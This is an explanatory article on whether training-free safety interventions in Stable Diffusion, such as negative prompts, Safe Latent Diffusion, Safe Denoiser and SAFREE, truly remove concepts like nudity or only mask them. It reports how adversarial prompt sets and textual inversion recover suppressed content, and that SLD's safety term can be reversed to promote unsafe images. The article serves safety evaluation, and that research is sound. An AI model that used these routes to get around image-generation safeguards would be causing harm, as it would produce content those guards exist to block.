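# Whether training-free interventions remove unwanted concepts from diffusion models or only mask them

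## How text-to-image diffusion models make images, and four meanings of "removed"

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture by starting with random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The model researchers study most is Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download. Models of this kind can draw nudity and violence, imitate an artist's style and repeat social stereotypes. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this without training a new model. A *training-free intervention* changes the computation during generation but leaves the weights unchanged, while a *weight edit* changes the weights.

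Papers on both kinds of method often say they "remove" or "erase" a concept, which can mean two different things. *Masking* keeps the concept out of the pictures, but the model can still produce it. After *removal*, the model can no longer produce the concept by any route anyone has tested, with or without text. The *bare model* is the model without the intervention, and the *guarded model* is the same model with it switched on.

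### One generation, step by step

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It has a text encoder, an image network and an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks that compress a picture and restore it.

Suppose a user types "a castle in the style of Van Gogh". The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text encoder then turns them into a list of vectors called the *text embedding*, written c. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions.

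The picture begins as a *latent*, a compressed array of numbers that at first holds only random noise. Compression by a factor of 8 along each side reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a 64 by 64 grid, which saves a great deal of computation. The image network is a U-Net, whose layers narrow to a small bottleneck and then widen again. At step t it receives the current latent z_t and the text embedding c, and it returns a *noise prediction*, ε_θ(z_t, c), which estimates the noise in the latent. Here θ stands for the network's weights. The sampling program subtracts part of this noise, passes the slightly cleaner latent back to the U-Net, and repeats the cycle, often about 50 times. Finally, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

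Developers train the U-Net by adding known noise ε to the latent of a real picture and adjusting the weights to reduce the squared error in its noise prediction, ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c)‖², averaged over many pictures, captions and noise levels. This objective is the same for wanted and unwanted pictures, so learning to reconstruct any kind of picture in the training set lowers the error.

The prompt acts on the picture through *cross-attention* layers inside the U-Net. Each such layer computes

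Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where the queries Q come from the image features and the keys K and values V come from the text embedding. Three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, produce them, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. For each location in the image, the layer compares that location's query with the key of every token, converts the results into shares that add up to one (the softmax), and mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. Where the castle is taking shape, the token "castle" will usually get a large share. The shares for one token across all locations form a map of where in the picture that word has influence.

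A text embedding on its own steers the picture rather weakly, so practically every system strengthens it with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, developers randomly replace some captions with an empty placeholder, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without text. At each step of generation the sampler runs both predictions and combines them. In the notation of Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the combination is

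ε̃_θ(z_t, c_p) = ε_θ(z_t) + s_g · (ε_θ(z_t, c_p) − ε_θ(z_t))

Here z_t is the latent at step t, c_p is the text embedding of the prompt p, ε_θ(z_t, c_p) is the noise prediction with the prompt, and ε_θ(z_t) is the noise prediction without it. The guidance scale s_g sets how strongly the prompt affects the result, and ε̃_θ is the prediction the sampler uses. With s_g = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with s_g = 1 the formula gives ε_θ(z_t, c_p). Larger values move the prediction past ε_θ(z_t, c_p), further away from ε_θ(z_t). Suppose the prediction for one number in the latent is 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. A scale of 7.5 then gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as (1 + w) · ε_θ(z_t, c_p) − w · ε_θ(z_t), which matches the version above when s_g = 1 + w.

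The bracketed difference is a direction from "any picture" towards "a picture of this prompt". The rule can also use directions that a user doesn't want. Safe Latent Diffusion, an early training-free intervention, subtracts a direction that points towards unwanted content.

### Why the models can draw unwanted content

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B-en, which contains more than 2.32 billion English image-text pairs from the web. It is part of a larger dataset, LAION-5B, whose creators labeled images that might be inappropriate but kept them so that users could decide whether to use them. Stable Diffusion's developers did not exclude those images.

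Schramowski and colleagues found that Japan stood out for nudity in both the dataset and Stable Diffusion's output. Of the 100 images in the dataset closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90% contained explicit nudity, against an average of 22% for 50 countries. The researchers then generated 100 images with the prompt "[country] body" for each of the same 50 countries and ran an automatic nudity detector on the results. It flagged more than 75% of the images for Japan, against an average of 35%. The prompts never mentioned nudity, so a filter that looks for forbidden words would have passed all of them. The two sets of percentages measure different things, and one phrase template is a narrow test.

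### Where a concept can be said to reside

A concept could be stored in the text encoder, in the link between text and image, or in the image network. Many erasure methods assume that it can be separated from other concepts, wherever it is stored. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes this as the assumption that concepts are at least partly disentangled inside the model. Experiments suggest that the separation is less clean than this.

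Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used causal tracing. They generated an image normally, then added noise to the embedding of the prompt's key word ("Van Gogh", for instance) so that the model no longer followed the prompt. Next they copied one layer's activations (the intermediate values it computes) from the normal run into the noisy run and checked whether this restored the right image. In the U-Net, many layers had some effect, and different layers mattered for style, objects, colour and action. Cross-attention layers had little effect, except for one in the middle of the U-Net that mattered for actions. In the CLIP text encoder, only the first self-attention layer had an effect, at the last token of the subject.

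Another paper by some of the same researchers, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), found that single place in the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not in SD-XL or DeepFloyd, which use other text encoders. The researchers also gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers the prompt "in the style of painting" while the others received the artist's name. Changing the text at two layers was enough to take the artist's style out of the picture in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three layers out of 70 were enough in SD-XL. In DeepFloyd, the layers that mattered varied with the prompt.

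The earlier experiment found cross-attention mostly unimportant, while the later one found a few cross-attention layers decisive. These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Restoring a layer shows whether that layer alone can bring a concept back. Changing the text that enters a layer shows whether the concept's name must reach that layer. Neither test shows where the network stores what Van Gogh's brushwork looks like. Some papers don't distinguish where the name enters the network from where the concept's appearance is stored. For example, *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) infers from the role of cross-attention in joining text to image that W_K and W_V "encode the model's concept representations". A safer reading is that these matrices control how a word retrieves visual knowledge, much of which may be stored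 elsewhere in the U-Net.

Nudity is harder to localize in the model than a painter's style. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) edited the single text-encoder layer that causal tracing had identified. On 931 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of real users' prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images, the edit reduced the rate of unwanted output from 24.81% to 7.09%. A more aggressive change at the same early stage reduced it to 0.75%, but a standard score of similarity between ordinary captions and their images fell from 0.310 to 0.187. They suggest that nudity emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and exposed skin, so no early text feature represents it alone.

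### Four meanings of "removed"

Most definitions in the field count a concept as removed when it is **absent from outputs**. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) requires only that a prompt naming the concept should not produce an image that shows it. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) requires the probability of an undesired image to be at most δ for every prompt in a chosen target set. A large sample with almost no undesired images is evidence of removal in this sense, and a rate above δ is evidence against it.

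If none of n independent images shows the unwanted concept, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so 300 clean images are compatible with one unwanted image in every hundred. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, also found that the usual yes-or-no classifiers often pass images that have collapsed into meaningless noise, so a method can score well by ruining the image. They propose instead to rate images as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or irrelevant.

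A concept is **unreachable from text** if no possible prompt makes the model generate it, not just none on a given list. This includes strings that nobody would write by hand. One adversarial prompt that produces the concept refutes the claim. A failed search for such a prompt supports the claim only provisionally, because the search may have been too weak. The support is stronger when the attack is stronger and the attacker has more access to the model.

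The gap between this meaning and absence from outputs can be very large. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a weight edit, on ten kinds of object and three art styles. A classifier recognised the supposedly erased concept in 4.4% of images made with ordinary prompts, 26.8% with prompts from an automated attack, and 71.2% with textual inversion, which searches directly for an embedding that produces the concept. Textual inversion tests a slightly different claim, whether the image network can still draw the concept when given a suitable embedding, because the embedding it finds need not correspond to anything a user could type.

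**Absent from the activations of a run.** The network's activations may still encode a concept even when the picture is clean. To check, a researcher can run the model with and without the intervention on the same prompt and starting noise and compare the activations, or train a small classifier to detect the concept at a chosen layer. If the classifier does well on the run with the intervention, that layer still contains information about the concept. If it does no better than chance, that is evidence that the concept is absent from that layer, though a better classifier might still detect it. Information that a classifier can detect may have no effect on the picture, so a researcher also has to change the activations and see whether the picture changes.

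Two interventions can produce the same harmless image through quite different internal computations, depending on when they act. One that rewrites the text embedding acts before the U-Net processes the prompt, while one that corrects the noise prediction acts after the U-Net has processed the prompt in full.

In the strongest sense, a removed concept is **absent from the weights**, meaning that the stored parameters are no longer enough to produce it under any conditions. Machine unlearning, a neighbouring field that tries to cancel the influence of particular training data, offers a natural standard for this, which is a model that never saw the concept. Such a model is rarely available, so researchers try to bring the concept back. Lu and colleagues searched for inputs that would do so, had the edited model fill in a masked part of a picture, had it finish an image that the original model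 had begun, and added extra noise during generation. Recovery by any of these routes is evidence against absence from the weights, but a probe that supplies part of a picture also supplies information, and the model may be using that instead of anything it stored. If every route fails, that is evidence for absence, though never conclusive.

Lu and colleagues also distinguish two ways a method could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edited model steers away from the concept but may keep the underlying knowledge. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept, whatever signal it is given. They drew this distinction for weight edits, so a method can change the weights and still only mask the concept.

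If a model's weights can no longer produce a concept, no prompt will elicit it and no output will show it. But the weights may still be able to produce a concept that no longer appears in outputs or that prompts no longer elicit. Removal from activations is harder to rank against the other three meanings, because it describes particular runs. The concept may be missing from the activations in one run and present in the next, or present in a run whose final image doesn't show it.

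### Two uses of "training-free"

The literature uses "training-free" to mean two different things. Kil and colleagues use it for methods that "preserve the original weights" and steer generation, as opposed to fine-tuning (further training) and edits that compute new weights from a formula. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) likewise describes training-free erasure as happening only at sampling time. Kim and Qi make the same distinction but use the term "inference-time intervention".

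Elsewhere, "training-free" means only that the method doesn't use gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights by which networks normally learn. Zhang and colleagues call their double-projection method training-free, yet it replaces a weight matrix W_0, such as W_K or W_V in cross-attention, with W = W_0 + ΔW. It first finds a harmless stand-in for the target concept by projecting the concept's embedding onto a space spanned by safe concepts. It then uses a formula to solve, within seconds, for a ΔW that makes the layer treat the target like the stand-in, under the constraint that ΔW has no effect on a list of concepts to preserve. Lee and colleagues' survey of training-free methods includes some that alter weights without gradient updates, such as UCE, and others that act only on the prompt or the sampling process.

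Double projection edits the weights, and whether it removes anything from them is an open question that experiments can address. A method that freezes the weights may take similar time and compute, but it cannot remove anything from them.

### What the definition settles

A training-free intervention leaves the weights θ unchanged, so switching it off restores the bare model exactly. By definition, then, it cannot make a concept absent from the weights. At most, it can produce a guarded model in which the concept is absent from outputs, unreachable from text, or absent from the activations when the model runs.

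Some of these methods depend on the concept still being in the network. Safe Latent Diffusion computes the direction it subtracts from the U-Net's noise prediction conditioned on a description of the unwanted content, and Schramowski and colleagues say that the method relies on the model's "already acquired knowledge" of inappropriateness. If the network had lost the concept, that prediction would not provide a useful direction to subtract.

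Three empirical questions remain. The first is how reliably the guarded model suppresses the concept, both for ordinary users and for people trying to get around the guard. The second is whether the intervention changes what the network computes during a run or only the final image. The third is whether weight edits do better. Changing the weights makes removal possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, UCE rewrites part of the cross-attention layers, but a well-chosen embedding still brought the concept back in most of the images.

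## Steering the noise prediction away from a concept

Early training-free interventions use the formula for classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed to push the noise prediction away from an unwanted concept.

### Negative prompts

Users of Stable Diffusion can enter a second text, the *negative prompt*, which lists what they don't want in the picture. The source code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion* shows how simple the mechanism is. The program encodes the negative prompt and uses it wherever it would otherwise use the empty placeholder. If c_n is the text embedding of the negative prompt, the guidance rule becomes

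ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, c_n) + s_g · (ε_θ(z_t, c_p) − ε_θ(z_t, c_n))

The U-Net still makes two predictions per step, so the negative prompt costs no extra computation. Research papers often write the rule a little differently. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, and Ahn, Yoon and Baik (2026), in *EGLOCE*, keep the prediction without text as the starting point and put the negative prompt only inside the bracket:

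ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t) + s_g · (ε_θ(z_t, c_p) − ε_θ(z_t, c_n))

For a single number in the latent, the U-Net might predict 0.10 without text, 0.40 with the prompt and 0.50 with the unwanted concept. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 then gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.35. The first negative rule gives 0.50 + 7.5 × (−0.10) = −0.25, and the second gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (−0.10) = −0.65.

Both rules act on every number in the latent at every step, even when the prompt has nothing to do with the unwanted concept. Schramowski and colleagues found that the resulting images always differ a great deal from the originals. They also object that people use negative prompts for many purposes, and can't do so if a safety system is already using the negative prompt.

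### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD, 2022) uses a separate noise prediction for the unwanted concept. At each step the U-Net makes three predictions: one without text, one with the prompt, and one with a description S of unsafe content, whose embedding is c_S. The default description is a list of twenty terms, including "hate", "nudity", "theft" and "cruelty". Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* explains how to read and change this text.

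The sampler combines the three predictions as follows:

ε̄ = ε_θ(z_t) + s_g · (ε_θ(z_t, c_p) − ε_θ(z_t) − γ)

γ = μ · (ε_θ(z_t, c_S) − ε_θ(z_t))

The safety term γ is a direction towards unsafe content, multiplied by a factor μ that has a separate value for every number in the latent. Two settings determine μ, the threshold λ and the safety scale s_S:

φ = s_S · (ε_θ(z_t, c_p) − ε_θ(z_t, c_S))

μ = min(1, |φ|) where ε_θ(z_t, c_p) − ε_θ(z_t, c_S) < λ, and μ = 0 elsewhere

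SLD leaves a number in the noise prediction unchanged if the prompt's prediction exceeds the unsafe prediction by λ or more. This one-sided test is a little odd, because SLD corrects prompt predictions far below the unsafe one but not those equally far above it.

The paper actually prints max(1, |φ|), and its pseudo-code repeats the max. The surrounding text only makes sense with min. Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid artifacts in the image, and that a larger s_S merely sets more of the values to 1. With max, the factor would never fall below 1 and could grow into the hundreds. The pseudo-code is not a reliable guide to such details anyway, since it also drops the leading ε_θ(z_t) from the guidance rule. The software instructions from Schramowski and colleagues fit the min reading too. They tell users to set the safety scale to 0 to get the original model's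 image. A scale of 0 makes φ zero, so the factor is 0 with min but 1 with max. (This is weaker evidence, because the code also has a switch that leaves out the third prediction altogether.)

Two refinements limit how much the picture changes. During a *warm-up* of δ steps the sampler doesn't apply γ, so the composition forms as it would in the bare model. *Momentum* then strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. The sampler keeps a running average ν of past safety terms and adds a share of it to the current one:

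γ_t = μ · (ε_θ(z_t, c_S) − ε_θ(z_t)) + s_m · ν_t

ν_{t+1} = β_m · ν_t + (1 − β_m) · γ_t

The average already builds up during the warm-up, so a picture that starts out heavily unsafe gets a stronger correction once the guidance begins. Schramowski and colleagues offer four presets:

| Preset | Warm-up δ | Safety scale s_S | Threshold λ | Momentum scale s_m | Momentum decay β_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
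| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Weak setting usually removes blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. Medium may put a nude figure in a bikini, while Strong and Max produce something closer to a dress.

### One number in the latent

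Take the same three predictions as before (0.10 without text, 0.40 with the prompt, 0.50 with the unsafe description) and the Medium preset, after the warm-up and ignoring momentum. The prompt's prediction minus the unsafe one is −0.10, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so SLD intervenes. The scaled difference φ is 1000 × (−0.10) = −100, and clipping reduces the factor to 1. The safety term is therefore 1 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.40, and the guided value is

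0.10 + 7.5 × (0.40 − 0.10 − 0.40) = −0.65

Without the safety term, the result is 2.35. With the printed max, the factor would be 100 and the result would be −297.65, which would ruin the image.

If the unsafe prediction is 0.20 instead of 0.50, the prompt's prediction exceeds it by 0.20, far more than the threshold, so μ is 0 and the guided value stays at 2.35. Under Max, where the threshold is 1.0, SLD would correct this number too, giving 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 1.60.

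The second negative-prompt rule also gave −0.65. When μ is 1, the two copies of ε_θ(z_t) inside the bracket cancel, and SLD becomes exactly that rule. With a safety scale of 1000, μ reaches 1 as soon as the two predictions differ by 0.001. In practice, SLD comes close to applying a negative prompt fully to some numbers in the latent and not at all to others. Max applies it to nearly all of them from the first step, and Schramowski and colleagues observed that Max often changes images about as much as a negative prompt does.

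Deleting γ from the formula restores 2.35 exactly. Nothing needs relearning, because the U-Net's prediction for the prompt was 0.40 all along.

### Results on I2P

To test SLD, Schramowski and colleagues built the I2P benchmark, which many later papers also use. They searched an online gallery of Stable Diffusion images with 26 keywords, took the prompts behind up to 250 images for each, and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts in seven categories. An automatic scorer found toxic language in only 1.5% of the prompts. The researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, Q16 or NudeNet, flagged it. Q16 covers a broad range of offensive content, and they set NudeNet to react only to exposed genitalia.

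| Images flagged as inappropriate | No guard | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Shocking | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| All seven categories | 39% | 18% | 29% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

The paper's conclusion that SLD mitigates better than a negative prompt holds only for the Strong and Max settings. Medium did no better than the negative prompt, and Weak did clearly worse. At these two lower settings, SLD's advantage is that it changes the picture less.

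The remaining 9% under Max is hard to interpret because Q16 tends to flag harmless images. The researchers put its false-positive rate at roughly that level, so the true figure could be much lower. Some prompts also do much worse than the average. If a user tries 25 of them, the worst should yield about 96% inappropriate images without a guard and about 60% under Max, though false positives inflate this number too. FID, a standard measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, worsened somewhat, from 14.43 for the bare model to 18.76 under Max. In a user study, however, people rated SLD's images as equal or better in about 63% of comparisons.

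These results are for a 2022 model and prompts whose writers weren't trying to defeat SLD. They are evidence that guidance can make a concept much rarer in outputs, but they provide little evidence about whether a determined user could still generate it.

### What the safety term needs from the model

The formula shows that SLD depends on knowledge the model retains. If the U-Net predicted the same noise with the twenty terms as without any text, γ would be zero and SLD would do nothing.

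Adding γ instead of subtracting it gives 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.30 + 0.40) = 5.35 in the example, which pushes the output strongly towards the unsafe prediction. Schramowski and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the guidance this way to build a model that generates mainly inappropriate images. The same safety term can suppress or promote unsafe content, which is a direct sign that the method masks the concept.

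SLD also does not remove the concept from the activations during a run. The U-Net processes the unsafe description in full at every step because the sampler needs the result. Given the same latent, the guarded model computes exactly the same prompt prediction as the unguarded model, and their activations differ only after the corrections have changed the latent. With the Weak setting, the first 15 of about 50 steps are identical in both models.

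This argument is limited, however, because SLD relies on the words of the description to move the noise prediction, and the model may know more about the concept than those words bring out. Ahn and colleagues describe a common kind of weight edit that trains the network until its prediction for a concept matches its prediction without text. If such an edit fully succeeded, SLD would have nothing to subtract, but the U-Net might still be able to draw the concept from some other embedding. So although a working safety term is evidence that the model has kept the knowledge, a safety term of zero wouldn't show that the knowledge is gone.

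The ideal test would be to run SLD on a model that never saw the concept. Schramowski and colleagues came closest with Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of the training images. They expected that removing all such material would hurt a model's ability to steer away from it, and advised against doing so. Their results show no such damage, since under Max the share of flagged images in the sexual category fell from 29% to 5%, compared with 35% to 6% in version 1.4. But the 29% rate without SLD indicates that the filtering had not removed the concept. The filtering did not extend to the text encoder, which other developers had trained beforehand, and the model evidently retained enough information about the concept for SLD to use.

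Later work suggests that this is the normal outcome of filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), who include two of SLD's creators, trained the same text-to-image model on sets of 100,000 to 8 million images in which the unsafe share ranged from 0% to 9.6%. They generated 10,000 images with each model and judged them with four classifiers. Even after they removed every training image that any of the four had flagged, 13.6% of the generated images were unsafe, and the figure rose to 23.1% when they trained on real images instead of synthetic ones. A model trained on filtered data therefore can't be assumed never to have learned the concept. Filtering did not measurably worsen three standard scores of image quality and fidelity to the prompt. This weakens the case for keeping unsafe images in the training data, although these scores don't measure whether safety guidance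 would work less well on the filtered models.

### Better directions, still from the same network

A single description of twenty different harms gives an imprecise direction to steer away from. *When Safety Collides* (2026) computed a separate safety direction for each category of harm, using the difference between the noise predictions for the harmful concept and for the prompt. The directions for different categories were inconsistent with one another, across prompts and across steps, so steering away from violence may mean steering towards another harm on the list. Kil and colleagues also criticise the combined direction, because a weak push along it leaves the harm in place and a strong one damages harmless parts of the picture.

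*Prototype guidance* replaces the one description with several more specific ones. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, point out that "violence" covers bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which look nothing alike. Their preparation for a broad concept has four stages:

1. They write 400 prompts that contain the concept, each with a twin that keeps everything else. In one pair, "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing".
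2. The model generates four images for each prompt and its twin, and CLIP's image encoder turns every image into a vector. Subtracting the twins' vectors leaves mainly the effect of the concept.
3. A clustering algorithm groups these differences. The centre of each cluster is an image prototype, which stands for one way in which the concept can appear.
4. For each image prototype, the researchers search for a short sequence of artificial token embeddings whose CLIP text vector points in the same direction. The search uses gradients, but it adjusts only these tokens and leaves all the model's weights alone.

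During generation, the program picks the text prototype p* closest to the user's prompt and subtracts its direction with a strength β:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t) + α · (ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t)) − β · (ε_θ(z_t, p*) − ε_θ(z_t))

Here c is the embedding of the user's prompt and α is the ordinary guidance scale. If no prototype is similar enough to the prompt, the program applies no negative guidance. This leaves harmless prompts unaffected, but a prompt that doesn't resemble any prototype can still produce the concept.

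Cai and colleagues report that, on I2P, prototype guidance reduced the share of images flagged by Q16 from 35.6% to 5.2%, compared with 5.7% for the best weight edit they tested. Their figures for SLD are unusable because its overall value, 35.6%, is identical to the unguarded model's and higher than SLD's own value in six of the seven categories. Prototype guidance depends on the model retaining knowledge of the concept, since the model has to draw the concept hundreds of times to supply the prototypes and then respond to them at every step of every guarded run.

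*Example-Based Spatial Guidance* (EBSG), Kil and colleagues' method, also divides a broad concept into families, such as "naked body" and "sexual acts" within sexual content. Each family has example images, keywords for the harm and keywords for a safe alternative ("clothed person" for "naked body"). The guidance rule then determines when to steer, where in the image, and towards what.

EBSG decides when to intervene by comparing two directions. Both start at the prediction without text; one leads to the prediction with the prompt and the other to the prediction with the harmful concept. EBSG starts to intervene when the cosine of the angle between them (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) exceeds a threshold, and continues until the end of the run.

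EBSG finds the place by using the U-Net's cross-attention layers to measure how strongly each location in the latent responds to a family's keywords and, separately, to the average CLIP vector of its example images. The images help with metaphorical prompts, such as one that implies a drug deal without mentioning it. EBSG keeps the stronger of the two scores at each location and assigns the location to the family that scores highest there. This produces a mask M_f for each family f, with values near 1 where that family seems to be forming.

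The correction adds, for each family, a push from the harmful keywords towards the safe ones:

ε̂_safe = ε̂ + s · Σ_f M_f · (d_f,safe − d_f,harm)

Here ε̂ is the prediction after ordinary guidance, s is the strength, and each d is the noise prediction for a set of keywords minus the prediction without text. Suppose one number in the prediction is 2.35 after ordinary guidance, and the predictions for that number are 0.50 with "naked body" and 0.30 with "clothed person". With a strength of 5 and a mask value of 1, the result is 2.35 + 5 × (0.30 − 0.50) = 1.35. With a mask value of 0, the number stays at 2.35.

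EBSG's name might suggest that the example images supply the knowledge of what to avoid. They don't. Kil and colleagues state in a footnote that the images only help to build the masks, while both the timing and the steering direction use text and the model's own noise predictions. *Detect and Guide* (2025) follows the same pattern. It uses about three labelled images per concept to learn where in the picture the concept appears, and then applies guidance of the SLD kind there. In both methods the examples make the intervention more precise, but the U-Net still has to know the concept in order to steer away from it. (*What adversarial prompts recover from guarded models* takes up how well EBSG performs, along with its four-way rating of images.)

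Other researchers have focused on how strongly to steer. Kim and colleagues object that SLD's factor grows with the distance between the prompt's prediction and the unsafe one, so it steers most strongly when the image is probably safe. This is true of the unclipped φ, but at the recommended scales nearly every active factor is 1 anyway. Dynamic negative guidance (Koulischer and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates at each step the probability that the unfinished image belongs to the unwanted kind, and adjusts the strength accordingly. According to Kim and colleagues, it requires extra training for the denoiser that represents the unwanted content. If so, this method also relies on a trained network for its information about that content, though not necessarily the network that generates the image.

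### Guidance from a folder of unsafe images

Kim and colleagues' *Safe Denoiser* is the clearest exception to the argument about retained knowledge. It uses a supplied set of unsafe images, rather than the U-Net's prediction of the unsafe concept, to calculate the direction to avoid.

The method works with the estimate of the finished image, which the sampler can calculate at any step from the noise prediction. Call this estimate x̂_data. It is an average over all the training images that could lie behind the current noisy latent, some of them safe and some unsafe. If p is the probability that the image behind the noise is an unsafe one, then

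x̂_data = (1 − p) · x̂_safe + p · x̂_unsafe

Solving for the safe part gives the paper's central theorem:

x̂_safe = x̂_data + β* · (x̂_data − x̂_unsafe), where β* = p / (1 − p)

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, but the derivation sets the strength of the push, β*, to the odds that the image is unsafe. Suppose p is 0.2, so β* is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the overall estimate for one number is 0.40 and the unsafe estimate is 0.80, the safe estimate is 0.40 + 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.80) = 0.30. In a two-dimensional demonstration, half the theoretical strength let samples fall into the unsafe region, while double the strength also kept them out of the harmless area around it.

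Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly in a real model. Kim and colleagues replace x̂_unsafe with an average of the supplied images, weighted by how likely each image is to produce the current latent when noise is added to it. Calculating the exact odds would require a pass through billions of training images at every step, so they estimate only the unsafe side of the ratio and multiply it by a hand-tuned constant. They also restrict the correction to the early steps, because a blend of unsafe images disturbs the fine detail later on. The theorem guarantees safe samples for the exact quantities, but not for this approximation. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), which adapts the method to models that generate text, adds that the approach assumes far more safe than unsafe data.

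For nudity, Kim and colleagues took 515 images from I2P that NudeNet gave a nudity probability above 0.6. They then tested Safe Denoiser in combination with SLD and with SAFREE, a method that alters the text embedding before it reaches the U-Net, on three sets of adversarial prompts designed to get past safeguards. The table gives the attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Guard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
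|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD and Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE and Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |

Safe Denoiser improved both methods on all three sets. On its own, it left 63.3% of the MMA-Diffusion attacks successful, so the image set is far from a complete description of nudity, though using more images helped. Kim and colleagues attribute SLD's poor result on MMA-Diffusion to the prompts, which don't explicitly mention nudity. I doubt this is the whole explanation, since SAFREE relies on detecting unsafe words in the prompt and still did much better than SLD. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, Safe Denoiser reduced the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell prompts from 30.4% to 20.3%.

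The experiments without text show more clearly where the knowledge comes from. Kim and colleagues used Safe Denoiser against the category "Chihuahua" in a model that generates images by category. The share of images in which a classifier recognised the breed fell from 68% to zero, although the images also became somewhat less accurate and less varied. The effect was smaller for a broader target. In a model that generates faces without any prompt, supplying female faces as the images to avoid reduced the share of women only from 64.0% to 55.6%. The researchers also gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", which made it imitate Munch's *The Scream* even though the prompt names neither the painter nor the painting. When they supplied four versions of the original as the images to avoid, Munch's style disappeared and Barbie remained. This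 is only one example, but a negative prompt would have required someone to think of Munch first.

So SLD, prototype guidance and EBSG need the model to know the concept they suppress, but not all guidance does. Safe Denoiser's correction would still be well defined in a model that had never learned the concept, though there would be little reason to use it. Its knowledge of the concept comes from the 515 nudity images, which may themselves have come from a diffusion model, since I2P is a collection of prompts.

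Ahn and colleagues' method, EGLOCE, instead uses CLIP to identify the unwanted concept. At chosen steps, it decodes the estimate of the finished image, measures with CLIP how well the image matches a description of the concept, and adjusts the latent to reduce the match. Because this guidance comes from CLIP, it can work even after a weight edit has changed how the U-Net responds to the concept's name. When they added EGLOCE to a model edited with ESD, a fine-tuning method, the rate of unwanted output fell on three of five prompt sets (from 29.1% to 22.8% on Ring-A-Bell, for example) and rose slightly on the other two.

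## Filtering the text signal before it shapes the image

Safe Latent Diffusion and its successors run the U-Net on the full prompt and then correct its noise prediction. Other training-free interventions act earlier, changing the text embedding or the cross-attention layers that feed it into the U-Net, so that the unwanted concept has less effect on the noise prediction.

### How SAFREE filters a prompt

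Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start from a list of terms for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The text encoder turns each term into a vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix C. All the weighted sums of the columns make up the concept's *subspace*, which is a line if there is one term and a plane if there are two. The matrix

P_C = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

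picks out the part of any vector that lies inside the subspace. Multiplying by I − P_C, where I is the identity matrix, leaves the part outside it.

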